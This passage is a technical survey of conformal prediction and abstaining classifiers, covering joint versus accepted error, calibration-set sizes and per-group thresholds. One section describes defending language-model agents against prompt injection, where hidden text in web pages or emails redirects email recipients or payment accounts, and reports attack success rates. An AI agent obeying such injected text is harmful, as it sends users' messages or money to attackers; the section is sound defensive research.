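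Trying so many pairs could let a bad one pass by luck. To prevent this, Rava and Gang compare the pairs in each class with one imaginary sequence of answers, each wrong with probability α. They prove that no unsafe pair can look better than this sequence after the same number of answers. They then compute the exact probability that the sequence ever looks good enough to pass, and set the pass mark to keep that probability small. The guarantee covers both classes at once with high confidence. If the total allowed failure probability is 5%, each class gets about 2.5%.

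They tested the method on 6,172 people from COMPAS, a dataset compiled to study predictions of reoffending in Broward County, Florida. Class 1 was people with no recorded offence in the following two years, and class 2 was people with one. The researchers used 4,000 people for calibration, set the same error limit for both classes, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits:

| Error limit for each class | Share of people the method left unclassified |
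|---|---|
| 20% | 95.8% |
| 25% | 64.0% |
| 30% | 35.5% |

At the 25% limit, the measured error in each class was below 25% in at least 95% of the splits. An older method that had to classify everyone kept the error in class 1 near its limit, but its error in class 2 was well above 25%. The two classes overlap so much on this score that meeting both limits requires leaving most people unclassified.

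Rava and Gang also ran the fixed sequence version of Learn then Test on the same data, and it left 79.0% of people unclassified at the 25% limit. In 342 of the 1,000 splits, it classified nobody because an early failure ended its search before any pair passed.

### Joint error and accepted error

The error rate of an abstaining classifier also depends on whether the requests it leaves alone count in the denominator. Joint error counts them and accepted error does not. By the definition of conditional probability,

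joint error = answer rate × accepted error.

An upper limit of α on joint error therefore limits accepted error only to α divided by the answer rate. When the assistant answers nearly everything, the two limits are almost the same. Basu's eight-intent assistant had an answer rate of 94.0%, so the 10% limit on joint error limited accepted error to 10.6%. The measured joint error was 6.3%, so 6.7% of the answers were wrong.

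The limit is much less informative on Basu's harder dataset, which has 20 intents and only 134 calibration requests. Basu calls the controlled quantity "marginal" risk but defines it as joint error. With a 10% limit, a Hoeffding bound and fixed sequence testing, the assistant answered 3.4% of the test requests, so its joint error could not have exceeded 3.4% even if every answer had been wrong. Any threshold at which the assistant answers fewer than 10% of requests meets a 10% joint-error limit, and a developer could establish this without checking any labels.

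With the exact binomial bound, the answer rate rose to 18.5%. The limit then ruled out some error rates, but it still allowed up to 54% of accepted answers to be wrong (10 / 18.5).

The measured results were much better than the guarantee, but the test set had only 146 requests. At the stricter threshold, the classifier answered five, all correctly. At the looser one, it answered 27, and the joint error of 2.1% that Basu reports at this answer rate corresponds to three mistakes. That is an accepted error of 11%, slightly more than the 10% that a reader might think is guaranteed.

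The same gap opens when a developer builds an abstaining classifier out of prediction sets, by acting only when the set contains exactly one label. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, worked out the error rate for two classes. An empty set is always wrong and a set with both labels is always right, so all the other errors fall on the single-label sets. If the sets miss the true label with probability exactly α, then

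accepted error = (α − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets).

If α is 10%, 2% of prediction sets are empty and 40% contain a single label, then a fifth of the single-label sets are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues prove the formula for a form of conformal prediction that receives each true label before making the next prediction. With one fixed calibration set, the formula needs a correction that shrinks as the calibration set grows.

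Giving every class its own threshold does not close this gap. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true label for 90% of fraud reports, but only 20% of fraud reports get a single-label set, and the assistant acts only on those. All the misses could be in that 20%, so the assistant could mislabel half of the fraud reports it acts on.

### Choosing the quantity to limit

Joint error suits deployments where the total number of mistakes matters and abstaining causes few problems. If a bank receives 10,000 requests a day and its staff can correct 100 wrong actions a day, a joint-error limit of 1% matches their capacity. Accepted error suits deployments where somebody relies on each answer. A doctor who reads an automated diagnosis needs to know how often such diagnoses are wrong, not counting the scans that the system passed to a colleague.

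The developer can limit either quantity within any kind of group. To limit how many fraud reports are lost, the bank could group requests by true label and limit joint error, since a report that the assistant hands to the language model is not lost. To limit the fraction of completed transfers that are mistaken, it could group requests by predicted label and limit accepted error.

Joint error within a class can be low just because the assistant seldom answers. If it answers 10 of 50 fraud reports and gets 6 wrong, the joint error for fraud is 12% (6 of 50), but the accepted error is 60% (6 of 10). For this reason, Rava and Gang chose accepted error within each true class.

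Accepted error has a similar weakness, because a system that answers one easy request in a thousand can have a very low accepted error and still be nearly useless. Xu and colleagues therefore require a minimum answer rate as well as a limit on the loss among accepted inputs. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) guarantees both with high confidence, along with a lower bound on the system's usefulness, defined as the value of its answers minus a penalty for its abstentions. If no threshold meets the requirements, the procedure reports that the task is infeasible.

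Accepted error is harder to control than joint error because its denominator also changes with the threshold. Yu and Liu avoid estimating the ratio directly by giving each abstention a value of 0 and each answer a value of its loss minus α. With a 10% limit, a wrong answer counts as 0.9 and a right one as −0.1. The accepted error is within the limit exactly when the average of these values is zero or less, so the method needs only an upper confidence bound on that average. The values for Basu's 27 answers, three of which are wrong, add up to 3 × 0.9 − 24 × 0.1 = 0.3, which is above zero, so the error is over the limit.

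### Groups within a tool call

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applied per-group control to AI agents, with groups defined by an attribute the system always knows. A language-model agent acts by calling tools and filling in their fields. To send an email, for example, it supplies a recipient, a message body and perhaps attachments. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or an incoming email to change what the agent writes in those fields. Outside text may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should not determine who receives the email or which account gets a payment.

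The researchers sorted fields by role. "Target" covers recipients and payment accounts, "content" covers text such as message bodies, and other roles include commands and credentials. A detector scores each field, with higher scores for fields that resemble untrusted text more than they resemble the user's request. The system allows a field if its score is at or below a threshold, and otherwise restores a trusted value or blocks the call.

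The loss for a field is 1 if an attacker changed it and the system allowed it, and 0 otherwise. For each role, the method runs conformal risk control using only that role's calibration fields and an error limit chosen for that role.

Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% overall limit would permit a violation rate of about 8% among them. The experiments replayed recorded runs of six language models on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a shared threshold with a 10% overall limit let through violations in 10.5% of target fields, while separate thresholds let through none. The 10.5% figure comes from a single split of the data, and another analysis in the paper found an average of 5.0% over 20 splits. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent, the shared threshold had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through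 every attacked target field.

Part of this difference arises because the shared threshold had a 10% limit and the separate target threshold had a much tighter one. A fairer comparison in the same paper set a 1% limit for target fields throughout. Four shared thresholds that weighted the fields differently each exceeded 1% on at least one model, and the worst reached 21.2%. Separate thresholds had average violation rates of 0.0% to 0.3% across the six models. This comparison used a detector with access to the attacker's text, which a real system would not have.

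With a detector that a real system could use, the extra protection was expensive:

| Averages over six models | No defence | Shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 39.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Harmless fields changed or blocked | 0% | 16.4% | 30.6% |
| Tasks completed, if the system rejects suspicious calls | 35.1% | 27.4% | 9.9% |
| Tasks completed, if it restores trusted values | 35.1% | 35.0% | 25.2% |

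These completion rates are estimates from recorded runs, so they leave out anything an agent might do to recover after a blocked call. The guarantee also covers only field values, not attacks that persuade the agent to use the wrong tool or skip a step.

The quantity that Rahman and colleagues limit is a joint one, because its denominator includes fields that nobody attacked. For each role,

violation rate = share of fields attacked × share of attacked fields allowed.

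In the AgentDojo runs, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of target fields, so the violation rate was close to the share of attacks that got through. In ordinary use, attacks might be rare. If they affected 0.5% of recipients, a system that let all of them through would still meet a 1% limit on violations. The researchers address this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, which limits the share of attacks that get through, however common attacks are. The system doesn't need to identify which new fields are under attack, because it applies the same threshold to all fields in a role.

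Credentials were too rare for a guarantee of their own. Even with no violations among a role's n_g calibration fields, conformal risk control cannot certify a limit below 1/(n_g + 1). A 1% limit therefore requires at least 99 fields, but each split of the data had between 0 and 22 credential fields. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands instead. The system let through no credential violations in the tests, but the guarantee applies to the pool's average. Because the other roles are more common, that average can stay within the limit even if credentials exceed it.

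## How many calibration examples a class needs

A simple formula gives the 99 fields that a 1% limit requires. Every kind of guarantee has a minimum number of calibration examples, and for a 10% limit the minimums range from 9 to several hundred. Each minimum can be found by supposing that the classifier gets all n_g of a class's calibration examples right. If that doesn't satisfy the rule, no result with n_g examples can, so the class needs more.

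### The minimum for each guarantee

Split conformal prediction sets a class's threshold at the k-th smallest of its calibration scores, where k is (n_g + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With five examples and a 10% limit, k is 5.4 rounded up to 6, but there is no sixth score. The threshold is then infinite and the label enters every prediction set, as Ding and colleagues point out. The guarantee still holds, but the label's presence in a set no longer tells the user anything. A k-th score exists only if

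n_g ≥ 1/α − 1.

That is 9 examples for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

A high-confidence guarantee needs more. A class whose true error rate is exactly α has a probability of (1 − α)^n_g of getting through n_g examples without a mistake. The exact binomial bound certifies the class, meaning that it accepts the record as proof that the error rate is within the limit, only if this probability is at most δ. This requires

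n_g ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α),

or 22 examples when α and δ are both 10%. No cleverer test can certify a class on 21 clean examples alone. A class with an error rate barely above 10% produces such a record almost 11% of the time, so the test would be wrong more often than δ allows. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, calls this minimum the certification floor.

Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n_g)) to the observed error. With no mistakes, the margin alone has to be at most α, so

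n_g ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

This gives 116 examples. If the developer also divides δ among 100 thresholds, the count rises to 346.

Hoeffding's margin is so wide because it is the same at every observed error rate. It has to cover the most variable case, a classifier that is wrong half the time, even when the classifier in question is almost always right. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, developed margins that shrink when the losses vary little. In the form given by the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the margin is

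√(2V ln(2/δ)/n_g) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n_g − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the losses. With a perfect record, V is zero and only the second term remains, which leads to a minimum of 71 examples.

The table gives the minimums with δ at 10%. The conformal minimum does not depend on δ.

| Guarantee | Minimum n_g | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal (expected value) | 1/α − 1 | 9 | 19 | 99 |
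| Exact binomial | ln δ / ln(1 − α) | 22 | 45 | 230 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 1 + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3α) | 71 | 141 | 701 |
| Hoeffding | ln(1/δ)/(2α²) | 116 | 461 | 11,513 |
| Hoeffding, δ shared by 100 thresholds | ln(100/δ)/(2α²) | 346 | 1,382 | 34,539 |

Halving the error limit roughly doubles the first three counts but quadruples the Hoeffding ones. At a 1% limit, Hoeffding's bound needs 50 times as many examples as the exact one. When every answer is either right or wrong, there is little reason to use any bound but the exact one. Basu compared the bounds on the full set of 549 calibration requests for the eight-intent assistant, using fixed sequence testing throughout. With a 5% limit, the assistant answered 51.5% of requests under Hoeffding's bound and 83.9% under the exact one. With a 1% limit, no threshold passed under Hoeffding's bound, while the assistant still answered 48.5% of requests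 under the exact one.

### Why a class's own data cannot beat the conformal minimum

The figure of nine examples might seem to be a quirk of the conformal formula. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that it is a limit on a much wider family of rules. Let B be the largest possible loss. If

n_g + 1 < B/α,

then any deterministic rule that uses only the group's own examples, and that keeps the expected loss within α for every exchangeable distribution, has to fall back on its most cautious setting when it sees a perfect record. They call this the local-support barrier.

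Suppose a class has four calibration examples, the error limit is 10%, and a miss has a loss of 1. Suppose also that, after seeing four perfect examples, a rule picks a threshold t that can leave labels out. Now suppose there are five examples in random order, four of them perfect and one whose true label scores above t. The rule calibrates on the first four, and the fifth is the new input. The bad example comes last one time in five. When it does, the rule sees four perfect examples, picks t, and misses, so its error rate is at least 20%, which is above the limit. In general, with n_g calibration examples and a loss of B for a miss, the expected loss is at least B/(n_g + 1).

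This argument covers only perfect records. Aldirawi and Guo also show that if the threshold can take any value in an interval, a rule that ignores the order of the examples must return its most cautious setting, whatever the examples are.

The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness, borrow data from other classes, or assume something about the shape of the data. A rule that tosses a coin, for example, can get below the barrier in a limited sense. With four examples, it could use the highest calibration score half the time, with a 20% chance of a miss, and return every label the other half. Its average miss rate would be 10%, but half of its prediction sets would still be useless.

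The minimum number of calibration examples rises when a loss can exceed 1. Aldirawi and Guo tested this on 2,428 retinal photographs graded from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. The loss was the number of grades between the true grade and the nearest grade in the prediction set, with a maximum B of 4 and a limit α of 0.1. Each grade therefore needs at least B/α − 1 = 39 calibration images. Grade 3 averaged 23.5 and had fewer than 39 in all 100 random splits, so the method had to put grade 3 in every prediction set. A single threshold shared by all grades avoided this, but its average loss on grade-3 patients was 0.248, about two and a half times the limit.

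Above the barrier, small classes face a milder problem, which Aldirawi and Guo call rank granularity. A threshold chosen from n_g scores can produce only certain error rates. With nine examples and a 10% limit, the threshold is the highest score, which a new example exceeds 1 time in 10. With 18 examples, the rule still has to use the highest score, and the error rate falls to 1 in 19, or 5.3%. The nineteenth example lets it use the second-highest score, and the error rate returns to 2 in 20. For all-or-nothing losses without ties, the expected loss is

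(B/(n_g + 1)) × ((n_g + 1)α/B, rounded down).

Between 9 and 18 examples, extra data therefore makes the prediction sets more conservative than the user asked for. Aldirawi and Guo prove that for losses of this kind, no deterministic rule that ignores the order of the examples can avoid the shortfall. The shortfall is always smaller than B/(n_g + 1), so it hardly matters for a class with hundreds of examples.

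### Luck with a small calibration set

A class that meets the conformal minimum can still have low coverage if its calibration set is unrepresentative. Its coverage follows the same kind of beta distribution as overall coverage, with n_g in place of n. For ten examples and a 10% error limit, the threshold is the highest of the ten scores, and coverage follows a Beta(10, 1) distribution. Ding and colleagues calculate that coverage falls below 80% for 10.7% of calibration sets. This is 0.8¹⁰, the probability that all ten examples come from the 80% of the class with the lowest scores.

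The same calculation for other class sizes gives:

| Examples in the class | Average coverage | Chance of coverage below 90% | Chance of coverage below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 35% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 39% | 6.9% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 43% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 90.1% | 45% | 0.2% |

More calibration examples make a large shortfall in a class's coverage unlikely, although the chance of some shortfall rises towards one half. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* gives the variance of this coverage as about α(1 − α)/(n_g + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many examples.

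With many classes, some will almost certainly have coverage well below the target. If a classifier has 1,000 classes with ten calibration examples each, about 107 of them will have coverage below 80%, even though each class has a valid 90% guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 calibration examples enough for most purposes, but few rare classes will have that many. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compared calibration sets of 1,000 and 100 examples in simulation. With 100, coverage varied so much that the average guarantee was no longer a useful guide to a particular predictor's coverage.

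The remedy is to use a higher score as the threshold. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, worked out how much higher, first with Hoeffding's inequality and then exactly with the binomial distribution. For a class with 22 examples, the ordinary conformal rule uses the second-highest score, and coverage has a 34% chance of being below 90%. Using the highest score cuts this chance to 9.8%, which gives a high-confidence guarantee with δ at 10%. The exact binomial bound has the same count of 22 because the calculation is the same, with a missed label in place of a wrong answer. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, turns this into a procedure for two-class problems called the Small-Sample Beta Correction. The user chooses a coverage and a failure probability, and the procedure finds the least cautious calibration score that satisfies both.

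### What mistakes cost

With prediction sets, the developer can always set the threshold at the highest calibration score, so a clean record is available at the price of larger sets. An abstaining classifier may be confidently wrong on some calibration examples, and each mistake raises the number of examples it needs. For e mistakes, the exact bound requires the smallest n_g at which a classifier with an error rate of α would make e or fewer mistakes with probability at most δ. With α and δ both at 10%:

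| Mistakes | Examples needed | Observed error rate | Chance that a class with a true error rate of 5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0% | 32% |
| 1 | 38 | 2.6% | 43% |
| 2 | 52 | 3.8% | 51% |
| 3 | 65 | 4.6% | 59% |
| 4 | 78 | 5.1% | 65% |

The last column shows why collecting only the minimum number of examples is a poor plan. A class with a true error rate of 5% is well within the limit, but with 22 examples it will fail to get a certificate about two times in three.

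Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, calculate how many examples a class needs to be likely to pass. They find the largest number of mistakes a class can make and still pass, then the probability that a class with a given true error rate makes no more than that. They call this probability the certificate's availability. For a single class with a true error rate of 5%, an error limit of 10% and a failure probability of 5%, an availability of 80% requires 179 answered examples.

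A group needs far more calibration examples when its true error rate is close to the limit. Priye and colleagues give the number for each of 50 groups that share the same failure probability, with a limit of 10%. Each group needs 450 answered examples if the true error rate is 5%, and 13,407 if it is 9%. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the limit, which here shrinks from five points to one.

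A developer can widen the gap by raising the threshold, since the remaining answers are usually more accurate. But a higher threshold also leaves fewer answers, and only answered examples count as evidence about accepted error. A rare class can therefore fail at a low threshold because it has too many errors and at a high one because it has too few answers.

### Certifying many classes at once

The exact bound's failure probability applies to one class at a time. If a developer certifies eight classes separately with δ at 10%, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 57%. For all the certificates to hold together with probability 1 − δ, the developer can apply the Bonferroni correction to the classes, dividing δ by their number, K. The minimum for each class becomes

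n_g ≥ ln(K/δ) / (−ln(1 − α)).

| Classes certified together | Error-free examples needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22 |
| 8 | 42 |
| 20 | 51 |
| 150 | 70 |

The number of examples each class needs grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, so doubling the number of classes adds only six or seven examples to each. Priye and colleagues found the same slow growth when they allowed for mistakes. At a true error rate of 5%, one group needs 179 answered examples, while each group needs 287 when there are 5 groups, 450 when there are 50, and 600 when there are 500. The total grows faster, and 50 groups need 22,500 examples, about 126 times as many as one group, mostly because each group needs its own sample.

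Conformal guarantees have no failure probability δ to divide among the classes, so each class needs only nine examples at a 10% limit, however many classes there are. The developer has to accept that some classes will exceed the limit because their calibration examples happened to produce a bad threshold, and that nobody will know which classes these are.

Equal shares of δ are often wasteful. Suppose two classes have 25 and 60 error-free examples. With a 5% share each, both would need 29, so the smaller class could not be certified. But 25 error-free examples need a share of only 7.2%, and 60 need only 0.2%, so a split of 8% and 2% certifies both classes. The developer has to set the shares from the class sizes alone, before looking at the errors. Priye and colleagues found that unequal shares allowed their systems to answer more requests.

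It also helps to drop classes that are too small to pass even without errors before dividing δ. For this reason, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, leave out every group with fewer than 30 calibration examples. But a cutoff of 30 can be too low. One of their experiments had five groups, and if five groups share a failure probability of 10% equally, each needs at least 38 error-free examples to certify a 10% error limit. A group of 35 would then use up a fifth of δ even though it could not be certified.

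### From examples to labelling effort

A developer who labels randomly chosen requests finds an example of class g once in every 1/p_g requests on average, so collecting n_g examples takes about

n_g / p_g

labelled requests. For an intent with a 1% share of the traffic, the conformal minimum of 9 takes about 900 requests, the exact binomial minimum of 22 takes 2,200, and Hoeffding's 116 takes 11,600. These are averages. For a 90% chance of finding at least 22 examples, the developer has to label about 2,800 requests.

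If the guarantee limits the error rate among requests the classifier answers, only answered examples count toward the number needed. When the classifier answers half of the requests in the class, the effort of collecting enough examples doubles again.

Groups based on an attribute can require much less labelling. A developer who wants a guarantee for Spanish requests can pick out the Spanish ones first and label only those, so getting 22 examples takes only 22 labels. This also works for groups based on predicted labels, but not for groups based on true labels, because nobody knows which requests are fraud reports until somebody has labelled them. Labelling only the requests that the classifier predicts are fraud reports would save work, but it would leave out the fraud reports that the classifier misses. The sample would then make the classifier look better than it is, and the guarantee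 would not hold.

### Basu's test of single intents

Basu tried to certify each intent separately, with the error limit and the failure probability both set to 10%. He split the calibration requests by true intent and looked for a threshold in each group that kept its joint error below the limit. An assistant could not apply these thresholds to new requests, because their true intent is unknown, but the test shows how quickly splitting by intent leaves too few examples in each group.

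On MASSIVE, the dataset with eight intents, only calendar checks qualified. This intent had 167 calibration requests, while the other seven had between 32 and 78 each. The classifier got 92.2% of those 167 right. With an empirical Bernstein bound and fixed sequence testing, the certified threshold was 0.30. At that threshold, the assistant answered 60.7% of the calendar requests in the test half with a joint error of 0.6%, so about 1% of its answers were wrong. Hoeffding's bound with a Bonferroni correction could not certify even this intent.

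On NyayaBench v2, the dataset with 20 intents, the largest intent had 16 calibration requests. No intent qualified.

Basu concludes that a guarantee for each intent requires either roughly 120 calibration examples per intent or a method that pools similar intents. For a typical assistant with 10 to 20 intents, Basu recommends guaranteeing only the overall error rate and monitoring the error rate of each intent.

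The figure of 120 is Hoeffding's minimum of 116, rounded up, and it is misleading. It is higher than necessary because Hoeffding's bound is loose. The exact bound requires only 22 examples if none are mistakes, and it allows seven mistakes in 120 examples, while Hoeffding's allows none. But 120 is too low for a developer who uses Hoeffding's bound, because it assumes no mistakes. If 3% of a class's requests are both answered and wrong, that developer needs 235 examples.

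The choice of bound also determined the result on MASSIVE. Basu's version of the empirical Bernstein bound has larger constants than the textbook one and needs at least 103 examples, so the seven smaller intents would have failed even if the classifier had never made a mistake. All seven are large enough for the exact bound. An intent with 32 requests could use any threshold at which the classifier makes no mistakes, and one with 78 could use any threshold at which it makes at most four. For calendar checks, the exact bound allows 11 mistakes among 167 requests, compared with two under Basu's formula, so the assistant could probably have answered more than 60.7% of them.

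The gain for the smaller intents would depend on how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. The classifier was wrong on about 9% of all test requests, which suggests about three mistakes in an intent with 32 requests. If those three had the lowest scores, the assistant could answer the other 29. If the scores ranked no better than chance, the highest-scoring mistake would rank below about seven right answers on average, and the assistant could answer less than a quarter of the requests. So the exact bound would certify these intents, but in some of them the assistant might answer very few requests.

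The certificates would also be separate, each with its own 10% chance of failure. Certifying all eight intents together requires 42 error-free requests for each intent, but the smallest has only 32.

No intent in NyayaBench v2 can qualify at these settings, because the largest has 16 calibration examples and 22 are needed. Even if all 16 are classified correctly, that shows only that the intent's error rate is at most 13.4%. With a 20% limit, 11 examples without errors are enough, so the largest intent could qualify.

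Larger datasets do not necessarily have larger classes. Basu also used CLINC-150, which has 11,250 calibration examples for 150 intents (an average of 75 each), and Banking77, which has 6,468 for 77 (an average of 84). Certifying every intent at once would take 70 error-free examples per intent in CLINC-150 and 64 in Banking77, so an intent of average size would qualify only if the classifier made no errors on it.

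### How small calibration sets perform in practice

Balaji's experiments, from October 2026, measured how guarantees perform with about as much data as a well-stocked class would have. Seven open language models, with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters, solved school mathematics problems step by step. Each solution received a separate score estimating whether it was right, and the system accepted solutions above a threshold meant to limit accepted error, with δ at 10%. Each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems. Balaji treated these as one group, so the results show how the guarantees would perform for a single class before δ is divided among classes.

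The standard method in the experiments used the exact binomial bound and divided δ among up to 20 thresholds. Dividing δ among 20 thresholds raises the required number of examples exactly as much as dividing it among 20 classes, so a 10% error limit requires 51 accepted solutions if none are wrong. If 5% are wrong, the limit requires about 195, which is more than any of the calibration sets contained.

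Balaji set the error limit at three quarters of each model's error rate, so accepting everything would exceed it. For 15 of 21 combinations of model and score, the method found an acceptable threshold in at most 10% of random calibration sets. The answer rate averaged 5% across all combinations. The choice of bound does not explain these results, because the exact binomial test is the most powerful non-randomized test for right-or-wrong outcomes, and neither of the two alternatives Balaji tried beat it on any combination.

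A better model can be harder to certify. Qwen3-8B got about 9% of the problems wrong. With the error limit set at that rate and 74 calibration problems, the method needed 58 accepted solutions with no mistakes among them. A typical calibration set contained about seven mistakes, so all of them had to be among the 16 lowest-scoring solutions. With the model's own confidence as the score, this happened in 2% of calibration sets.

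Fixed sequence testing avoids dividing δ, but the search must not start at a threshold too strict to pass. Balaji fixes the thresholds using the training data and starts at one expected to accept one to four times the minimum number of solutions, with the multiple chosen by simulation before calibration. Starting at the minimum worked badly because a single mistake ended the search. With the better starting point, the method found an acceptable threshold in 28% of calibration sets instead of 10%, and the average answer rate rose from 5% to 16%.

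Balaji also points out a danger in certificates that are rarely issued. The failure probability counts every calibration set, including those that produce no certificate. If a method issues a certificate with probability P, then

chance that an issued certificate is wrong ≤ δ / P.

When P is at most δ, this bound is 100% and rules nothing out. In a simulation with 78 calibration problems, an overall error rate of 22% and an 11% limit, the standard method issued a certificate for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. The guarantee still held easily because the method almost never issued a certificate. Most of the failures were mild. Across seven simulated settings, the true error rate behind a wrong certificate was typically 4% to 12% above the limit in relative terms, such as a true rate of 11% with a 10% limit.

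Suppose an assistant has 100 rare intents, each with a true error rate of 12% and 22 calibration examples, and the developer tests each one separately at a 10% limit. Each intent has a 6% chance of showing no errors, so about six will be certified, all of them wrongly. Dividing δ among the intents prevents this, but each intent then needs 66 error-free examples to be certified.

The quality of the ranking matters as much as the number of labels when planning a calibration set. Balaji simulated a model with a 16% error rate and a 12% limit, and measured the ranking by the chance that a right answer scores above a wrong one. At 76%, the improved method found an acceptable threshold for most calibration sets of about 200 problems, and accepted half of the solutions with about 500. At 66%, the method accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 problems.

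## Calibrating each group separately

A developer with enough labelled examples in every group can treat each group as a small population of its own. The literature calls this Mondrian calibration, after Piet Mondrian's paintings of separate coloured rectangles, or classwise calibration when the groups are the true labels. The groups must not overlap, and the developer has to define them without looking at the calibration data. The procedure has three steps:

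1. Sort the calibration examples into groups.
2. Compute a threshold for each group from its own examples, with n_g in place of n in the usual formula.
3. For a new input, work out which group each candidate label would put it in. Return the label if its score is at or below that group's threshold.

If the groups are attributes such as language, every candidate label for an input faces the same threshold.

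### A two-class example

Suppose a bank wants prediction sets for card payments, with the labels "fraud" and "genuine" and a 10% error limit. The score is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. The calibration set has 99 genuine payments and 9 frauds. The fraud scores are 0.30, 0.42, 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.66, 0.72, 0.78 and 0.85. The two highest genuine scores are 0.45 and 0.38, and the 90th smallest genuine score is 0.20.

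A shared threshold would be the 99th smallest of all 108 scores, which is 0.38. It covers 98 of the 99 genuine payments and one of the nine frauds.

With separate thresholds, k for frauds is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so their threshold is the highest fraud score, 0.85. For genuine payments, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so their threshold is 0.20. The label "fraud" now enters the set if its probability is at least 15%, and "genuine" enters if its probability is at least 80%.

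| Probability of fraud | Set with a shared threshold | Set with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | {genuine} | {genuine} |
| 17% | {genuine} | {genuine, fraud} |
| 30% | {genuine} | {fraud} |
| 70% | {fraud} | {fraud} |

The set in the third row leaves out a label even though its probability is 70%. This can happen because the limit also allows misses on 10% of genuine payments, and the missed payments are those that look most like fraud. In the calibration data, 17 payments get the set {fraud}, and nine of them are genuine. More than half of the bank's unambiguous fraud warnings are therefore false, even though the guarantee holds for each true label.

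The guarantee for frauds comes from applying the ranking argument for split conformal prediction to frauds alone. Suppose the next payment is a fraud. All 109 payments are exchangeable, so swapping the new one with any of the nine earlier frauds leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and every position that held a fraud still holds one. So given which payments are frauds, the ten frauds are exchangeable among themselves, and the new score exceeds all nine others with probability at most one in ten. Aldirawi and Guo prove the exchangeability step for any groups that do not overlap, whether the input, the label or both define them.

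The genuine payments play no part in this argument. Adding a million of them would not change the fraud threshold.

### Losses other than a simple miss

Aldirawi and Guo extend separate calibration to conformal risk control. Each group g gets its own error limit α_g and its own largest possible loss B_g. Its threshold is the smallest value for which

(n_g/(n_g + 1)) × (average loss in group g) + B_g/(n_g + 1) ≤ α_g.

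The guarantee is that

expected loss, given that the new example belongs to group g, ≤ α_g.

As in ordinary conformal risk control, adding labels to the prediction set must never increase the loss. B_g must be a true upper bound on the loss in group g. The largest loss in the calibration data may not be one, because the next loss could be larger.

When labels define the groups, the final set mixes labels admitted under several thresholds, so the loss in one group can depend on the thresholds of the others. Aldirawi and Guo avoid this by computing each group's calibration loss as though the set could contain only that group's labels. The final set contains every label in that restricted set and perhaps some from other groups. Extra labels cannot raise the loss, so the limit still holds.

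This can make the sets more cautious than necessary. Suppose one group is disease grades 0 to 2, another is grades 3 and 4, and the loss is the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the set. For a patient with grade 3, the final set {2} is only one grade off. But the calibration for grades 3 and 4 excludes the 2, which leaves an empty set with the maximum loss. On the retinal photographs, where the limit was 0.1, calibrating three broader groups of grades separately cut the average loss among severe cases from 0.208 to 0.036. The loss can fall so far below the limit partly because labels from neighbouring groups also end up in the set.

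Aldirawi and Guo also ran a simulation with three equally common groups and ordered labels. The largest loss was 4, and the limit on the average loss was 0.5. Over 500 runs, a shared threshold met the limit with an average loss of 0.497, but the average in the hardest group was 1.091. The other two groups must have averaged about 0.20. Separate thresholds brought the loss in each group close to 0.5, and the prediction sets contained 2.22 labels on average.

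They also used the method of risk-controlling prediction sets to give each group a high-confidence guarantee. This increased the average set size by about 8%, to 2.39 labels.

### When a group has too few examples

A group with fewer than B_g/α_g − 1 examples gets the maximum threshold, which admits every label in the group. The damage from this default depends on how the developer defined the groups.

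When groups are defined by an attribute, having too few calibration examples in one group affects only that group's prediction sets. If a bank's assistant has only five calibration requests in Welsh and a 10% error limit, each Welsh request gets a set containing every intent, but requests in other languages are unaffected.

When a group defined by the true label defaults, its label enters every prediction set, so every prediction is affected. If 30 of 1,000 classes default, every set contains at least 30 labels. The effect is worse for a system that acts only on single-label sets. If one class defaults, the only possible single-label set contains that class, so the system can never act on any other, and if two classes default, it can never act.

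### Who pays for the guarantee

Above the minimum, too, the effect of protecting a hard group depends on the kind of group. With attribute groups, only the hard group gets fewer answers. Suppose an assistant answers only requests that score at or above a threshold, and uses a separate threshold for Spanish. The error limit on accepted answers and the failure probability are both 10%. Of 200 Spanish calibration requests, 160 score at least 0.6, and the assistant gets 16 of those wrong, far too many to certify a 10% limit. At a threshold of 0.85, it would answer 78 and get four wrong, which just passes the exact binomial test. The assistant can then answer 39% of Spanish requests, while the threshold for English stays the same.

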